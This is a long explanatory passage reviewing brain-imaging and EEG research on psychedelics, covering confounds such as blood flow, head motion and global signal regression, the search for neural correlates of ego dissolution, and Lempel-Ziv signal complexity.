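Psilocybin affects human blood vessels too. Larsen, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *Acute psilocybin and ketanserin effects on cerebral blood flow*, scanned 28 healthy volunteers to compare psilocybin with ketanserin, which blocks the serotonin 2A receptor. Psilocybin lowered blood flow across the brain by about 11.6% at its peak and narrowed the internal carotid artery, one of the main arteries to the brain, by 10.5%. Ketanserin did not lower blood flow. People with more psilocin in their blood, and people who felt the drug more strongly, had larger decreases.

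In the first Imperial College study, Carhart-Harris and colleagues interpreted the fall in blood flow after psilocybin as a decrease in neural activity. But if the drug narrows a main artery in proportion to the dose that reaches the blood, the people who absorb the most will have both the strongest experiences and the largest drops in flow, whether or not their neural activity falls. Narrower vessels would also fit the older finding that the brain uses more glucose after psilocybin.

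In people, the evidence that psychedelics change coupling is weaker than the evidence that they reduce overall blood flow. Siegel and colleagues planned a check for altered coupling. They knew when each stimulus appeared in their picture-and-phrase task, so they could compare the size of the blood response with and without psilocybin. The response was smaller in primary visual cortex and did not change reliably elsewhere. The smaller response could be a neural effect, because recordings in animals show that psychedelics weaken the response to light. The size of a response is also a poor guide to how long it lasts, which is what changed in the mice. Padawer-Curry and Bauer's team reanalysed these scans and found possible signs of altered coupling.

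Joshua Siegel helped to lead both the mouse study and the human one, and neither team sees them as conflicting. Padawer-Curry told The Transmitter that functional MRI still measures something real about the brain, but that it is a mistake to treat all of it as neuronal. He prefers to say that it measures neurophysiology, a combination of many processes. Bauer adds that connectivity changed most in the same regions whether the team measured neurons or blood, which is good evidence that the scans show the right places. Padawer-Curry's broader view helps less in the search for an NCC, which is by definition a set of neural events. Researchers looking for one need to know what share of the signal comes from neurons.

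### Head movement, heartbeat and breathing

The scanner measures small cubes of brain at fixed positions, so when the head moves by even half a millimetre, a cube at the edge of the cortex may take in fluid or white matter, and the signal jumps in many cubes at once. Software can realign the images but cannot remove the whole jump. The remaining error tends to raise correlations between neighbouring regions and lower them between distant ones. The hubs of the default mode network lie far apart, at the front and back of the brain, so movement could make them look less connected than they are. It would be less likely to increase the measured coupling between distant association and sensory areas.

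People move more on psychedelics. In *An international mega-analysis of psychedelic drug effects on brain circuit function*, Girn and colleagues dropped every scan in which the head had moved more than half a millimetre since the previous image in over 15% of the images. This removed 41 of 560 scans. Six volunteers moved so much that the researchers excluded them altogether. Of the other 29 dropped scans, 22 came from drug sessions and seven from placebo sessions, although the pooled data contained somewhat more drug scans to begin with. Dropping scans may also bias the sample if the people who move most have the strongest experiences.

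Girn and colleagues then checked whether people who moved more on the drug also had larger changes in connectivity. The correlations were weak to moderate, and their pattern across the brain did not resemble that of the drug's effects. The team also repeated the analysis with a stricter method that splits each scan into components and deletes those that look like movement. The drug's effects were smaller but had a broadly similar pattern. Either the main method had left some noise in, or the stricter one had removed some real signal.

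In St Louis, Siegel and colleagues discarded images when the head had moved more than 0.3 millimetres and included movement in their statistical model. Even heavy movement in sober scans had far less effect than psilocybin. Volunteers who moved more did not give the experience higher ratings on the questionnaire.

The heart affects scans because each beat shifts the tissue near large arteries, and because a faster heart rate or higher blood pressure changes how much blood reaches the brain. *Mescaline Alters Cerebellar Function, Global Connectivity, and Frequency-Selective Acoustic Gating*, a study of awake rats, lists these effects as a limitation that brain imaging of drugs cannot fully avoid. An inactive injection does not raise the heart rate, so comparing the drug with it cannot separate the drug's direct action on the brain from the effects of a faster heart rate.

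The St Louis team dealt with this by using methylphenidate, which had only a small effect on connectivity. That rules out a faster heart as the main cause of psilocybin's much larger effect. But methylphenidate did lower connectivity within sensory, motor and auditory regions, much as caffeine does, and Siegel and colleagues found the same pattern in 487 children who were taking stimulants. The mega-analysis found its most consistent decreases within networks in the visual and somatomotor networks, and at least part of those decreases may come from increased arousal, which many drugs can cause.

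When people breathe faster or more deeply, carbon dioxide in the blood falls and vessels narrow almost everywhere in the brain, so the signal drops in most regions together. Irregular breathing during a scan therefore adds a slow fluctuation that all regions share, which raises the correlations among them. Researchers can record breathing with a belt around the chest and subtract its effect. Girn and colleagues instead measured the main fluctuations in white matter and in the fluid around the brain, where there is little neural signal, and removed them from the cortical signal. They accept that some physiological noise probably remained. Still, breathing should push most correlations in the same direction, whereas on psychedelics some pairs of networks became more coupled and others, such as the visual and somatomotor networks, became less coupled.

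### Global signal regression

A more drastic way to deal with breathing and movement is to average the signal over the whole brain and remove that average from every region. Researchers have argued for years about this method, called global signal regression, because it changes the correlations it is supposed to clean. As an example, the table gives the signals at four moments in a toy brain with only two networks, X and Y.

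| Moment | X | Y | Average | X after removal | Y after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | −3 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |

Before the average is removed, X and Y have a correlation of 0.8. Afterwards it is −1, because whenever X is above the average, Y is below it by the same amount. In a real brain, too, the signals left after removing the average must add up to zero at every moment, so they cannot all be positively correlated. The shift is smaller with more networks. If 17 networks began with fluctuations of equal size and equal correlations, whether 0.2 or 0.8, every pair would end at −1/16, or about −0.06.

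A shift that was the same on drug and placebo would cancel out in the comparison, but a shift does not cancel if the drug changes the signal that brain regions share. Suppose each region's signal has a private part with variance 1 and a part shared with the whole brain, with variance *G*. The correlation between any two regions is then *G*/(*G* + 1). If *G* is 1 on placebo and 0.5 on the drug, the correlation falls from 0.5 to 0.33 across the whole brain. Global signal regression is right to remove this fall if the shared part comes from breathing, because the fall is then an artefact, but it removes a real effect of the drug if the shared part comes from neurons. Researchers cannot tell which is the case from the scan alone.

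Girn and colleagues therefore reported all their results with and without the regression. After the regression, estimates of coupling between networks mostly became more positive, as they would if the drugs had weakened a shared signal. But estimates of coupling within networks became more negative, which a weaker shared signal would not produce. So the regression affected the data in a more complicated way than in the toy example. The increases in coupling between association and sensory networks appeared with and without it.

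### Blinding and expectancy

In a double-blind study, neither the volunteers nor the researchers who deal with them know who has received the drug. Ten of the 11 studies in the mega-analysis had this design, but a volunteer who sees the walls appear to move half an hour after swallowing a capsule knows it contained the drug, and the staff will probably guess too. Girn and colleagues acknowledge that true blinding is hard to maintain.

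Failed blinding matters most for volunteers' reports of their experience. Many volunteers have read that psychedelics dissolve the self, so those who know they have taken one may look for that experience and describe ambiguous feelings in those terms. The way researchers recruit makes this more likely. *How to set up a psychedelic study* (2025) notes that people who have taken psychedelics before may be safer to study in a stressful setting such as a scanner, but that people who haven't may come with fewer expectations. It adds that this advantage may shrink as public discussion of the drugs grows. Experienced volunteers are also better at recognising the drug.

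Girn and colleagues think that expectations are less likely to affect resting scans than ratings. This is plausible because people can't deliberately synchronize activity in their caudate nucleus (part of the dorsal striatum) with activity in their visual cortex. But expectations can still affect scans indirectly, because anxious or excited people breathe differently, move more and think about different things. Siegel and colleagues found that a simple task reduced psilocybin's effect on connectivity, so volunteers' mental activity during a scan affects the results.

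An active placebo is a comparison drug with noticeable effects of its own. Methylphenidate speeds up the heart, so volunteers may wonder for a while which drug they have taken. But it does not imitate hallucinations, and everyone in the St Louis study had taken a psychedelic before, so they probably soon worked out which drug they had been given. MDMA and amphetamine produce stronger feelings than methylphenidate. *What fMRI studies say about the nature of the psychedelic effect*, a review of study designs, lists an experiment in which 25 volunteers took LSD, MDMA, amphetamine and a placebo in four sessions. Most of the LSD studies it lists compared the drug only with a placebo. In 2021, Felix Müller and colleagues reported that MDMA also changes connectivity within networks, and argued that such changes are therefore not specific to psychedelics.

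One session in St Louis helps separate the effect of expectation from that of the drug. The volunteer who vomited soon after a dose had scans that then looked like sober ones. This was apparently in the second round, when participants knew they were getting psilocybin, so the volunteer had good reason to expect a psychedelic experience, yet that expectation did not produce the brain pattern. This is only one session, and vomiting may have changed what the volunteer expected, but more experiments could test expectation deliberately by giving some people a placebo and telling them it is psilocybin.

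### How well the network findings hold up

The increase in coupling between association and sensory networks held up after checks for movement, with or without removing the global signal, and in comparison with a stimulant. Altered blood flow could also explain the increase, because a longer blood response would raise correlations between networks. In the model of Zirkel and colleagues, however, it raised them almost everywhere. On the real drugs, coupling rose for some pairs of networks and fell for others, and average coupling within nearly every network fell. For blood vessels alone to produce this, the drugs would have to change the blood response differently across regions, in a pattern that matches these results. The mouse study of DOI shows that regional differences do occur, so this explanation is still possible.

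Psilocybin lowers blood flow across the brain and LSD does not appear to, yet the two drugs changed connectivity in virtually the same way in the mega-analysis. This also counts against blood vessels being the main cause of these changes, since the two drugs should then have produced different patterns. The argument isn't conclusive, because resting blood flow and neurovascular coupling can change separately, and nobody has yet compared how the two drugs affect coupling in people.

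The decrease in connectivity within networks is far more open to these objections. Stimulants also lower connectivity within sensory and motor networks. In the default mode network, the estimated decrease was already small and uncertain, and head movement and global signal regression both tend to push the estimate in the direction researchers expected. This weakens the case that the breakdown of the default mode network is a correlate of losing the sense of self, unless the people whose networks change most are also those who report losing it.

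## Matching brain changes to what people report, with the sense of self as the test

Researchers have found several brain changes that are larger in people who report more ego dissolution, but these findings have rarely been replicated. The best-known effect of psychedelics on the brain, the loss of separation between brain networks, does not seem to predict ego dissolution. A drug scan can differ from a placebo scan for many reasons unrelated to experience, so a brain change is a better candidate for a content NCC if it is large in people who had a particular experience and small in people who took the same dose but did not have that experience.

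Ego dissolution is the most promising experience to study in this way. The sense of being a self is part of nearly all ordinary experience, so the usual experiments, which compare experiences such as seeing horizontal and vertical stripes, cannot isolate it. Psychedelics weaken the sense of self in people who stay awake and can describe the change. People on the same dose also differ widely in how much of it they lose, so researchers can correlate the degree of loss with changes in the brain.

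### How researchers collect reports

Most studies use questionnaires that volunteers fill in at the end of the day. For example, Mason, Kuypers and colleagues (2020), in *Me, myself, bye*, scanned people between one and two hours after they took psilocybin or a placebo, and gave them questionnaires six hours after the dose. Such scores rely on memory and cover several hours, and the strongest part of the experience may have come outside the scanner. One person in a large study at Monash University in Melbourne felt very little until the MRI session was over, so a score for the whole day would have been a poor guide to their experience during the scan.

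Ratings in the scanner avoid much of this problem. In the Imperial College LSD study, volunteers pressed buttons after each scan to rate six statements from 0 to 20. One was "I experienced a dissolving of my self or ego", rated from "no more than usual" to "much more than usual". In *Increased global functional connectivity correlates with LSD-induced ego-dissolution*, Tagliazucchi, Roseman and colleagues preferred these ratings because they referred to the time of the scan, and because no item on the Altered States of Consciousness scale directly mentions ego dissolution.

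Each rating has to summarize several minutes of experience, and volunteers may understand "self or ego" in different ways. The rating is also hard to separate from the strength of the drug's effects. Of the other five ratings, overall intensity correlated most strongly with ego dissolution, so a brain measure that seems to follow one may follow the other instead.

Interviews give more detail. People describe the experience in their own words, and the interviewer can ask what a phrase meant or go back over a particular moment. The Monash researchers asked open-ended questions the next day. One volunteer described melding with the scanner, the floor, the walls and the air, while another lost track of who and where they were. These sound like different changes, yet both people might have given the same high rating for ego dissolution. But interviews take place after the experience, so they rely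 on memory, and the interviewer's questions can influence the answers. Researchers must also turn the answers into numbers before they can correlate them with a scan. The Monash team used the interviews to illustrate the experience and the questionnaires for the statistics.

### Brain changes that go with ego dissolution

In their 2016 LSD study, Carhart-Harris and colleagues compared brain changes in 15 volunteers with the ratings the volunteers gave in the scanner and the questionnaire they completed at the end of the day. The table gives the main correlations.

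| Brain change under LSD | What volunteers reported | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker coupling between the parahippocampal and retrosplenial cortex | Ego dissolution | 0.73 |
| The same weaker coupling | Changed meaning of things | 0.82 |
| Weaker connectivity within the default mode network | Ego dissolution | 0.49 |
| Less separation between networks | Ego dissolution | 0.12 |
| Stronger coupling of primary visual cortex with other regions | Complex imagery | 0.74 |
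| More blood flow in visual cortex | Complex imagery | 0.64 |

The parahippocampal cortex lies next to the hippocampus. The retrosplenial cortex lies between the posterior cingulate and the back end of the corpus callosum, the fibres joining the brain's two halves. Both help people remember events and know where they are. The visual measures correlated more strongly with imagery than with ego dissolution, and the parahippocampal measure showed the reverse. If the volunteers had differed only in how strongly the drug affected them, all the brain measures should have correlated with all the ratings. This selectivity is the study's best evidence that it found correlates of particular experiences.

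The other results are less encouraging for the idea that the self depends on intact networks. The researchers had predicted that people whose networks became less separate would report more ego dissolution, but they found no reliable relationship. Measurements from the prefrontal seed region did not correlate with any rating under LSD, although its weaker coupling with the posterior cingulate had been central to their 2012 account of psilocybin. Connectivity within the default mode network did correlate with ego dissolution, at 0.49, but the reported p-value of 0.03 fits a one-tailed test, which counts only results in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would give about 0.06. With 15 people, the true correlation could be anywhere from zero to about 0.80. Even the correlation of 0.73 could reflect a true value as low as 0.35.

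In the same volunteers, Tagliazucchi and colleagues divided the whole brain into 401 regions and calculated each region's global connectivity (its average correlation with all the others). LSD raised global connectivity in much of the association cortex and in the thalamus. People who reported more ego dissolution had larger increases on both sides of the brain in the angular gyrus, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, and the insula, which processes signals from inside the body. Of the six ratings, only ego dissolution had correlations that survived correction for the number of regions tested.

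Researchers who search hundreds of regions and keep those with the strongest correlations tend to overestimate the correlations. The remaining volunteers also moved their heads more on LSD than on placebo, even though the team had dropped five of the original 20 to reduce this problem.

Tagliazucchi and colleagues took their result to mean that extra communication between networks blurs the boundary between self and world. The correlation of 0.12 in the same people is hard to reconcile with that interpretation. Both results could be true if only a few regions matter, because the 0.12 comes from an average over eight pairs of networks, most of which may have nothing to do with the self. In that case, a general increase in communication between networks would not be the correlate of ego dissolution.

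The results for psilocybin are partly different. *Finding the self by losing the self* (Lebedev, Lövdén and colleagues, 2015) analysed scans of 15 people who were injected with 2 milligrams of the drug on one occasion and a saltwater placebo on another. People with more ego dissolution had weaker coupling between the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus and parahippocampal cortex, and the rest of the cortex. They also had less communication between the two halves of the brain and a less coherent salience network, a group of regions, including the insula, that respond to events that stand out.

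The medial temporal result agrees with the LSD study, although Carhart-Harris worked on both and the LSD team chose the parahippocampal seed because of earlier psilocybin findings. The salience network result does not agree, because under LSD the default mode network was the only one of 12 networks whose internal connectivity correlated with ego dissolution.

Lebedev and colleagues also found that people were more likely to lose their sense of self on psilocybin if certain regions of their executive network had less varied connections before the drug. Because these people still had their sense of self at that point, the less varied connections could make someone more susceptible to losing it but cannot be the neural correlate of the loss.

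Part of the disagreement may come from how the two studies measured ego dissolution. The philosopher Raphaël Millière notes in *Looking for the Self* (2017) that the psilocybin study used a score derived statistically from many ratings, whereas the LSD studies used a single item. The drugs also differed, and results from samples of 15 can easily disagree by chance.

Mason and colleagues measured brain chemistry instead of connectivity. They gave 30 people psilocybin (0.17 milligrams per kilogram of body weight) and another 30 a placebo, and used magnetic resonance spectroscopy, which estimates how much of a chemical a block of tissue contains. They measured glutamate, the brain's main excitatory transmitter, relative to a reference chemical. Compared with the placebo group, the psilocybin group had about 8% more glutamate in the medial prefrontal cortex and about 12% less in the hippocampus.

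The researchers related these levels to experience using canonical correlation, which finds the weighted mix of brain measures that best matches a weighted mix of questionnaire scores, then looks for further matches in what remains. The first match accounted for 36.3% of the variance and mainly linked high prefrontal glutamate with anxious ego dissolution. The second accounted for 28.2% and mainly linked low hippocampal glutamate with high scores on the Ego Dissolution Inventory, a questionnaire about loss of self. Mason and colleagues conclude that prefrontal glutamate is associated with frightening ego dissolution and hippocampal glutamate with pleasant ego dissolution.

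The division is less clear than that, because oceanic boundlessness, the blissful dimension, contributed substantially to both matches. The method also finds some relationship in any data. With four brain measures, three scores and 30 people, random numbers would produce three squared correlations that add up to about 0.41 on average, compared with 0.90 for Mason and colleagues. The relationship is probably real, but the percentages exaggerate its strength. In the psilocybin group, the team had usable glutamate readings from only 24 people for the prefrontal cortex and 21 for the hippocampus, and filled in missing values with statistical estimates.

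The hippocampus and surrounding tissue feature in the findings of both the psilocybin and the LSD studies, and in work by two separate groups, which makes this region the best-supported candidate so far. But nobody has yet chosen one of these measures in advance and shown that it predicts ego dissolution in a new, larger group of people.

### A larger study with four activities

The Monash study, PsiConnect, is the largest at a single site. For *Psychedelics align brain activity with context* (2026), Stoliker, Novelli and colleagues scanned 62 adults with no psychedelic experience before and after they swallowed 19 milligrams of psilocybin. Starting about 80 minutes after the dose, the volunteers rested for eight minutes, followed a guided meditation and listened to music, all with their eyes closed, and watched a silent film of moving clouds. They then had an EEG recording, and filled in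 questionnaires a little over five hours after the dose. Half later ranked the experience among the most meaningful of their lives.

On average, psilocybin made the brain's networks much less separate in all four activities. With eyes closed, connectivity within every network also fell, more clearly than in the mega-analysis. But the degree to which each person's networks were divided into separate groups (modularity) was almost unrelated to how mystical the person rated the experience (all correlations were below 0.15). In the LSD study, too, the loss of separation between networks had little relation to ego dissolution. The two studies used different drugs and measures but agree, so this loss of separation is unlikely to be the correlate of losing the self.

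Stoliker and colleagues suspected that averages over a whole scan hide what matters, so they used machine learning to track how brain activity changed from moment to moment. The scanner recorded each person's whole brain about once a second, and the researchers reduced each image to the activity of 332 regions. A program called CEBRA turned each image into a point in a three-dimensional space. It learns to place similar images close together and dissimilar ones far apart, and the version they used tends to group images recorded close in time. The points form a path showing how one person's brain activity changed over the four activities.

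The points for rest, meditation, music and film form four separate clusters if a person's brain activity was distinctive during each one, and overlap if it varied in the same way throughout. The researchers measured this by using a second program to identify which activity each point came from. In six people they examined closely, the program's accuracy rose from about 62% in the sober session to about 98% on psilocybin. Always guessing music, the longest activity, would be right about 36% of the time.

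The program was more accurate for people who had stronger experiences. Among the 54 people with complete data, accuracy had a correlation of 0.64 with scores on the Mystical Experience Questionnaire, which covers unity, positive mood, the loss of ordinary time and space, and difficulty putting the experience into words. With a sample this size, the true correlation is probably between 0.45 and 0.77. Accuracy was most closely related to blissful and boundary-dissolving experiences, less closely to visual effects, and not at all to anxiety. However, few volunteers felt much anxiety, so a correlation with it would have been hard to detect.

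Scientific American described the result wrongly when it reported that people who felt a strong sense of oneness had brain activity that "tended to look the same as each other". The researchers trained the program separately on each person, so each cluster contains moments of brain activity from only one person. Those moments were more alike within an activity if the person felt less separate from the world. The study also includes a second method, which maps brain regions instead of moments and averages over people, but the correlation of 0.64 does not come from it.

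To find out which networks mattered, the team also replaced one network's activity on psilocybin with the same person's sober activity and ran the analysis again. Accuracy fell most, by 6 to 8 percentage points, when they replaced the default mode network or the visual network. Both are among the networks that became more coupled to each other in the mega-analysis.

Stoliker and colleagues call the felt state "embeddedness", the experience of being continuous with one's surroundings. They propose it as an alternative to ego dissolution, which they consider hard to measure. The two are related. According to *Default Mode Network Modulation by Psychedelics*, a systematic review, volunteers in an LSD study who reported more ego dissolution in the scanner also had more mystical experiences. But people can feel at one with their surroundings without losing their sense of self, so the Monash result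 is only indirect evidence about the self.

The study had no placebo, and the volunteers, staff and analysts all knew which session was which. The missing placebo is a smaller problem when comparing people who all took the drug than when comparing the drug session with the sober one. But people who expected a profound experience may have paid closer attention to the music and the film and also given higher ratings. The study also had no active comparison drug, so it is unclear whether the pattern is specific to psychedelics or could come from anything that absorbs people in what they are doing.

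A bigger problem is that every volunteer did the activities in the same order, so each activity also corresponds to a particular period after the dose. If the drug's effects were rising or falling during the roughly 30 minutes of scanning, brain activity would drift, and the program would separate early points from late ones whatever the person was doing. The drift would presumably be larger in people with stronger effects, which could create a correlation with their ratings.

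Stoliker and colleagues reply that the sober scans followed the same order without forming clusters, and that the points for rest clustered tightly even though rest came first. The sober scans rule out ordinary scanner drift, but not drift caused by the drug. The result for rest does not settle the matter either, because the clustering score for rest depends on how far its points lie from those of the activities that followed. Repeating an activity would be a better test. If the pattern follows what people are doing, the points for two periods of rest, one before music and one after, should fall in the same place. The Imperial College volunteers rested, listened to music and rested again on LSD, so their scans could provide a first check.

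### Why a resting scan may not capture the psychedelic state

If what people are doing changes the pattern, researchers cannot treat a scan at rest as a picture of the psychedelic state in general. Adeel Razi, the Monash study's senior author, told ScienceAlert that context "is not just background to the psychedelic experience". Some of the Monash results support this without relying on machine learning. Psilocybin reduced the global connectivity of sensory areas when participants had their eyes closed, by up to 39% in places, but increased it during the film. The researchers also modelled how the hippocampus and the core regions of the default mode network influence one another, and the total change was about twice as large during the film as in any of the other activities.

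Siegel and colleagues found that doing a simple task weakened psilocybin's effect on connectivity. The setting may also affect the experience. *Setting may shape psilocybin's effects on the brain, preliminary study suggests* (Setionago, 2026) reports that people who took psilocybin in a calm room with music had stronger mystical experiences than people who took it inside an MRI scanner. Scanner studies may therefore record a weaker version of the state that researchers are trying to explain.

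Rest is also poorly controlled. One volunteer may be watching patterns behind closed eyelids while another is reliving a memory or worrying about the noise of the machine. Their brain activity may differ for those reasons, and averaging across them could miss a correlate that each of them has. Some of the earlier disagreement about global connectivity may come from these differences, though Stoliker and colleagues also blame global signal regression. They argue that, after this step, a region's global connectivity depends on how it correlates with the regions whose signals vary most.

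A correlate of ego dissolution should be present whenever a person's sense of self is weakened, whether they are resting or listening to music, and should fade when that sense returns. Testing this requires a rating for each activity, but the Monash questionnaires covered the whole session. The Imperial College volunteers rated each scan, including the one with music, but Tagliazucchi and colleagues analysed only the first resting scan.

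### What people lose when the self dissolves

A high rating for ego dissolution could mean that a person stopped thinking about their life and plans, no longer felt where their body ended, or had no sense at all that the experience was theirs. Philosophers disagree about whether the last of these is possible.

The philosopher Dan Zahavi has defended the view that every experience includes a minimal form of self-awareness. A pain, for example, feels like mine before I think about myself. If so, ego dissolution can remove a person's sense of their life story and bodily boundaries, but some sense of self must remain as long as there is any experience. Millière argues that reports of ego dissolution challenge this view. He suggests that the drugs disrupt an "embodied" self, the basic feeling of being a subject in a body, which the brain builds by combining sight, touch, balance and signals from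 inside the body. In *Psychedelics, Meditation, and Self-Consciousness* (2018), Millière and colleagues add that self-consciousness has several dimensions, so two people who both report losing the self may have lost different things.

People remember these episodes as something that happened to them. Defenders of minimal self-awareness can take this as evidence that the experience was already theirs at the time. But people fill in questionnaires after ordinary self-awareness has returned, and they may add the "I" when they remember. Ratings in the scanner do not resolve this, because judging one's own experience may require, or even restore, some self-awareness.

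In *Self unbound*, the philosophers Chris Letheby and Philip Gerrans offer a different account of what breaks down. They start from binding, the process by which the brain combines features such as colour and shape into a single object. They propose that the brain also binds perceptions, feelings and thoughts to a supposed owner, using predictive models that assume a stable, unchanging self. They think that no such self exists, but that assuming one helps to organise thought. When a psychedelic disrupts this binding, experiences continue but no longer seem to belong to anyone in particular.

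What the brain studies have correlated with brain activity depends on which of these views is right. If the self has several parts, the LSD findings may concern two of them. The angular gyrus belongs to a region that combines information from the senses, and its activity changes during illusions in which people feel they are outside their bodies. That would suit the embodied self. The parahippocampal and retrosplenial areas are more closely tied to memory and place, which would suit the autobiographical self. A strong dose may weaken both, and a single rating cannot separate them. There is slight evidence that volunteers make such distinctions. In *Differential contributions of serotonergic and dopaminergic functional connectivity*, connectivity measures weighted by the density of certain serotonin receptors accounted for 16 to 20% of the variation in ego dissolution under LSD, but did not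 correlate with disembodiment. The researchers thought of this test only after seeing other results, so it needs repeating.

On the binding account, researchers should look for a breakdown in coordination between the regions that maintain the model of the self, and no single region has to be the correlate. The weaker salience network under psilocybin fits this account, but the LSD study did not find the same weakening.

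Millière also warns that the correlates of ego dissolution may show only what is necessary for the sense of self, not what is sufficient for it. This is an important limit because an NCC is by definition sufficient. And if every experience includes some minimal self-awareness, none of these volunteers lost it. Its correlate would then be part of the state NCC, and comparing conscious people on the drug with conscious people on a placebo could not reveal it.

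## Electrical recordings: more varied spontaneous activity, unchanged response to stimulation

LSD and psilocybin make the brain's spontaneous electrical activity more varied, but psilocybin does not measurably change how complex the brain's response to a magnetic pulse is. Researchers normally use these two measures to tell conscious states from unconscious ones. Both are high in waking and low in deep sleep and under most anaesthetics, so either might track what makes a brain conscious at all. The two usually rise and fall together, and psychedelics are one of the few exceptions.

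Electrical recordings also avoid the problem of altered blood flow, which complicates the functional MRI results. But tense muscles in the face and scalp produce fast electrical signals that resemble brain activity, so researchers filter out high frequencies and discard the worst stretches of a recording.

### Lempel-Ziv complexity by hand

Signal diversity is how varied and hard to compress a signal is. Researchers usually measure it with Lempel-Ziv complexity, which Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published in 1976. It is roughly the number of instructions a computer needs to rebuild a string of digits. A repetitive string needs only a few, such as "go back two places and keep copying", but an irregular string needs many.

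A brain recording is a wavy line, so researchers first have to turn it into digits. In *Increased spontaneous MEG signal diversity for psychoactive doses of ketamine*, Schartner, Carhart-Harris and colleagues (2017) calculated the signal's strength at each moment and wrote 1 if it was above its average and 0 if it was below. Two seconds of recording from one place in the brain gave them 1,200 digits.

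A sixteen-digit string shows how the counting works. Each piece grows one digit at a time while it could still be a copy of something earlier in the string, and ends with the first digit that makes it new. A copy may overlap its source, so a single 0 can be copied repeatedly to make a run of 0s.

In the string 0001101001000101, the first piece is 0. The next two digits could both be copies of that 0, but the 1 after them could not, so the second piece is 001. A 1 has now appeared but 10 has not, so the third piece is 10. The fourth and fifth are 100 and 1000, for the same reason. The last three digits, 101, did occur earlier, but leftover digits at the end count as a piece, so the total is six.

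An alternating string needs only three pieces, because after 0 and 1 every later digit copies the one two places back. A string of zeros needs two.

Longer strings have more pieces, so researchers divide the count *c* by *n*/log<sub>2</sub>(*n*), which is about the number of pieces in a very long random string of *n* digits. This gives *c* × log<sub>2</sub>(*n*)/*n*. With 16 digits, log<sub>2</sub>(*n*) is 4, so the adjustment multiplies each count by 4/16.

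| String | Pieces | Count | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0001101001000101 | 0, 001, 10, 100, 1000, 101 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 0101010101010101 | 0, 1, 01010101010101 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 0000000000000000 | 0, 000000000000000 | 2 | 0.5 |

A score of 1 is supposed to mean that a string is as varied as a random one, but short strings score too high. Even the string of zeros gets 0.5. A string of 1,200 zeros would get about 0.02, so the adjustment works much better on strings as long as those from real recordings.

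Some teams use this formula, while others, including Schartner and colleagues, divide by the score of the same digits in random order. Schartner and colleagues also used a 1978 version of the algorithm, which splits both the irregular and the alternating string above into seven pieces and can distinguish such patterns only in longer strings. Scores from different laboratories are therefore hard to compare, and the useful comparison is between drug and placebo within a study.

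Researchers can score each place in the brain separately, which measures variety over time. They can also score a single string that lists the digits from many places at one moment, then at the next, and so on, which also picks up differences between places. Neither score measures how meaningful the activity is, since a long series of coin tosses would score close to the maximum.

### More varied activity on the drugs

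Most electrical recordings of the brain show prominent rhythms. The alpha rhythm, at about 8 to 12 cycles per second, is strongest at the back of the head when people close their eyes. The beta rhythm has roughly 12 to 30 cycles per second. Sensors outside the head detect a rhythm only if many neurons fluctuate in step, so researchers often interpret a weaker rhythm as a sign that neurons have become less synchronized. In 2013, Suresh Muthukumaraswamy and colleagues reported from MEG recordings that injected psilocybin weakened rhythms over a broad range of frequencies.

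Schartner and colleagues reanalysed those recordings, from 14 people, together with MEG recordings from 15 people on LSD and 19 on a low dose of ketamine. Ketamine is an anaesthetic that blocks a glutamate receptor. At low doses it leaves people awake but alters their perception and makes them feel detached from their bodies. All the volunteers had their eyes open.

For most people, activity was more diverse on the drug than on placebo. On the measure that showed this most consistently, scores rose in 12 of the 14 people on psilocybin, 14 of the 15 on LSD and all 19 on ketamine. The increase was statistically reliable for LSD and ketamine, but it was not reliable for psilocybin on any measure, although the paper's abstract describes a reliable increase for all three drugs. The largest increases were towards the back of the brain, where the alpha rhythm had also weakened.

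A strong, regular rhythm makes a signal repetitive, so a weaker one could raise the diversity score with no other change in the brain. To check this, the team made copies of each recording that kept the strength of every frequency but scrambled its timing, then divided the diversity of the real recording by that of its copies. Most people's scores still rose on the drugs, but generally by less, so weaker rhythms explained some but not all of the effect.

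The link between diversity and reported experience varied by drug. On psilocybin and ketamine, people whose diversity rose more tended to give the experience higher ratings overall, with correlations above 0.5. The two people whose diversity did not rise on psilocybin gave the lowest ratings. On LSD, only a rating of intensity given inside the scanner correlated strongly with diversity. This may be because the questionnaires covered the peak of the experience, about two hours before the recording. Schartner and colleagues also point out that people judge the strength of an experience by different standards, which weakens comparisons between their ratings.

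The same group had earlier found that diversity falls in deep sleep and under the anaesthetic propofol. The psychedelic recordings gave the first scores higher than those of ordinary waking, which raised the question of whether the drugs produce more consciousness or only a different kind.

Results like these fit the entropic brain hypothesis, which Carhart-Harris and colleagues put forward in 2014. Entropy here means how unpredictable a signal is, and Lempel-Ziv complexity is a good estimate of it for long strings. The hypothesis is that, within limits, a person's experience is richer when their brain's spontaneous activity is more unpredictable. On this view, deep sleep and anaesthesia are low-entropy states, ordinary waking is in the middle, and psychedelics raise entropy further. The relationship has limits because completely random activity would presumably support no experience at all.

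The hypothesis predicts that entropy rises and falls with the drug's effects, and a recent EEG study from Carhart-Harris's group fits this prediction. In Lyons, Spriggs and colleagues (2026), *Human brain changes after first psilocybin use*, 28 people who had never taken a psychedelic received 1 milligram of psilocybin as a placebo and 25 milligrams a month later. The researchers recorded EEG with the volunteers' eyes closed before each dose and 1, 2 and 4.5 hours after it. Lempel-Ziv complexity rose one and two hours after the large dose and was highest at two hours, when people felt the drug most strongly. The small dose had no effect on the recordings.

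People whose complexity rose more reported more psychological insight the next day and greater well-being a month later. Insight seemed to account for most of the link to well-being. But a next-day rating of insight is not a description of what the person was experiencing during the recording, so this is better evidence about the drug's lasting benefits than about a correlate of the experience. The alpha rhythm was also weakest at two hours, so the study cannot separate greater diversity from a weaker alpha rhythm. Most people felt nothing on the small dose, so it did not hide which dose they had taken.

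The effect of psychedelics on diversity depends strongly on whether the eyes are open. The psilocybin recordings that Schartner and colleagues analysed were made with eyes open and showed no reliable rise in diversity, while those of Lyons and colleagues were made with eyes closed and showed a clear one. In the Monash study, Stoliker and colleagues recorded EEG from the same people in several conditions about two and a half hours after the dose. Diversity was highest in the three closed-eye activities and lower during the silent film. Psilocybin also roughly halved the usual difference in alpha strength between open and closed eyes. LSD, too, raises diversity most when people have their eyes closed, and the link between diversity and their ratings breaks down while they watch a video.

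### How the perturbational complexity index works

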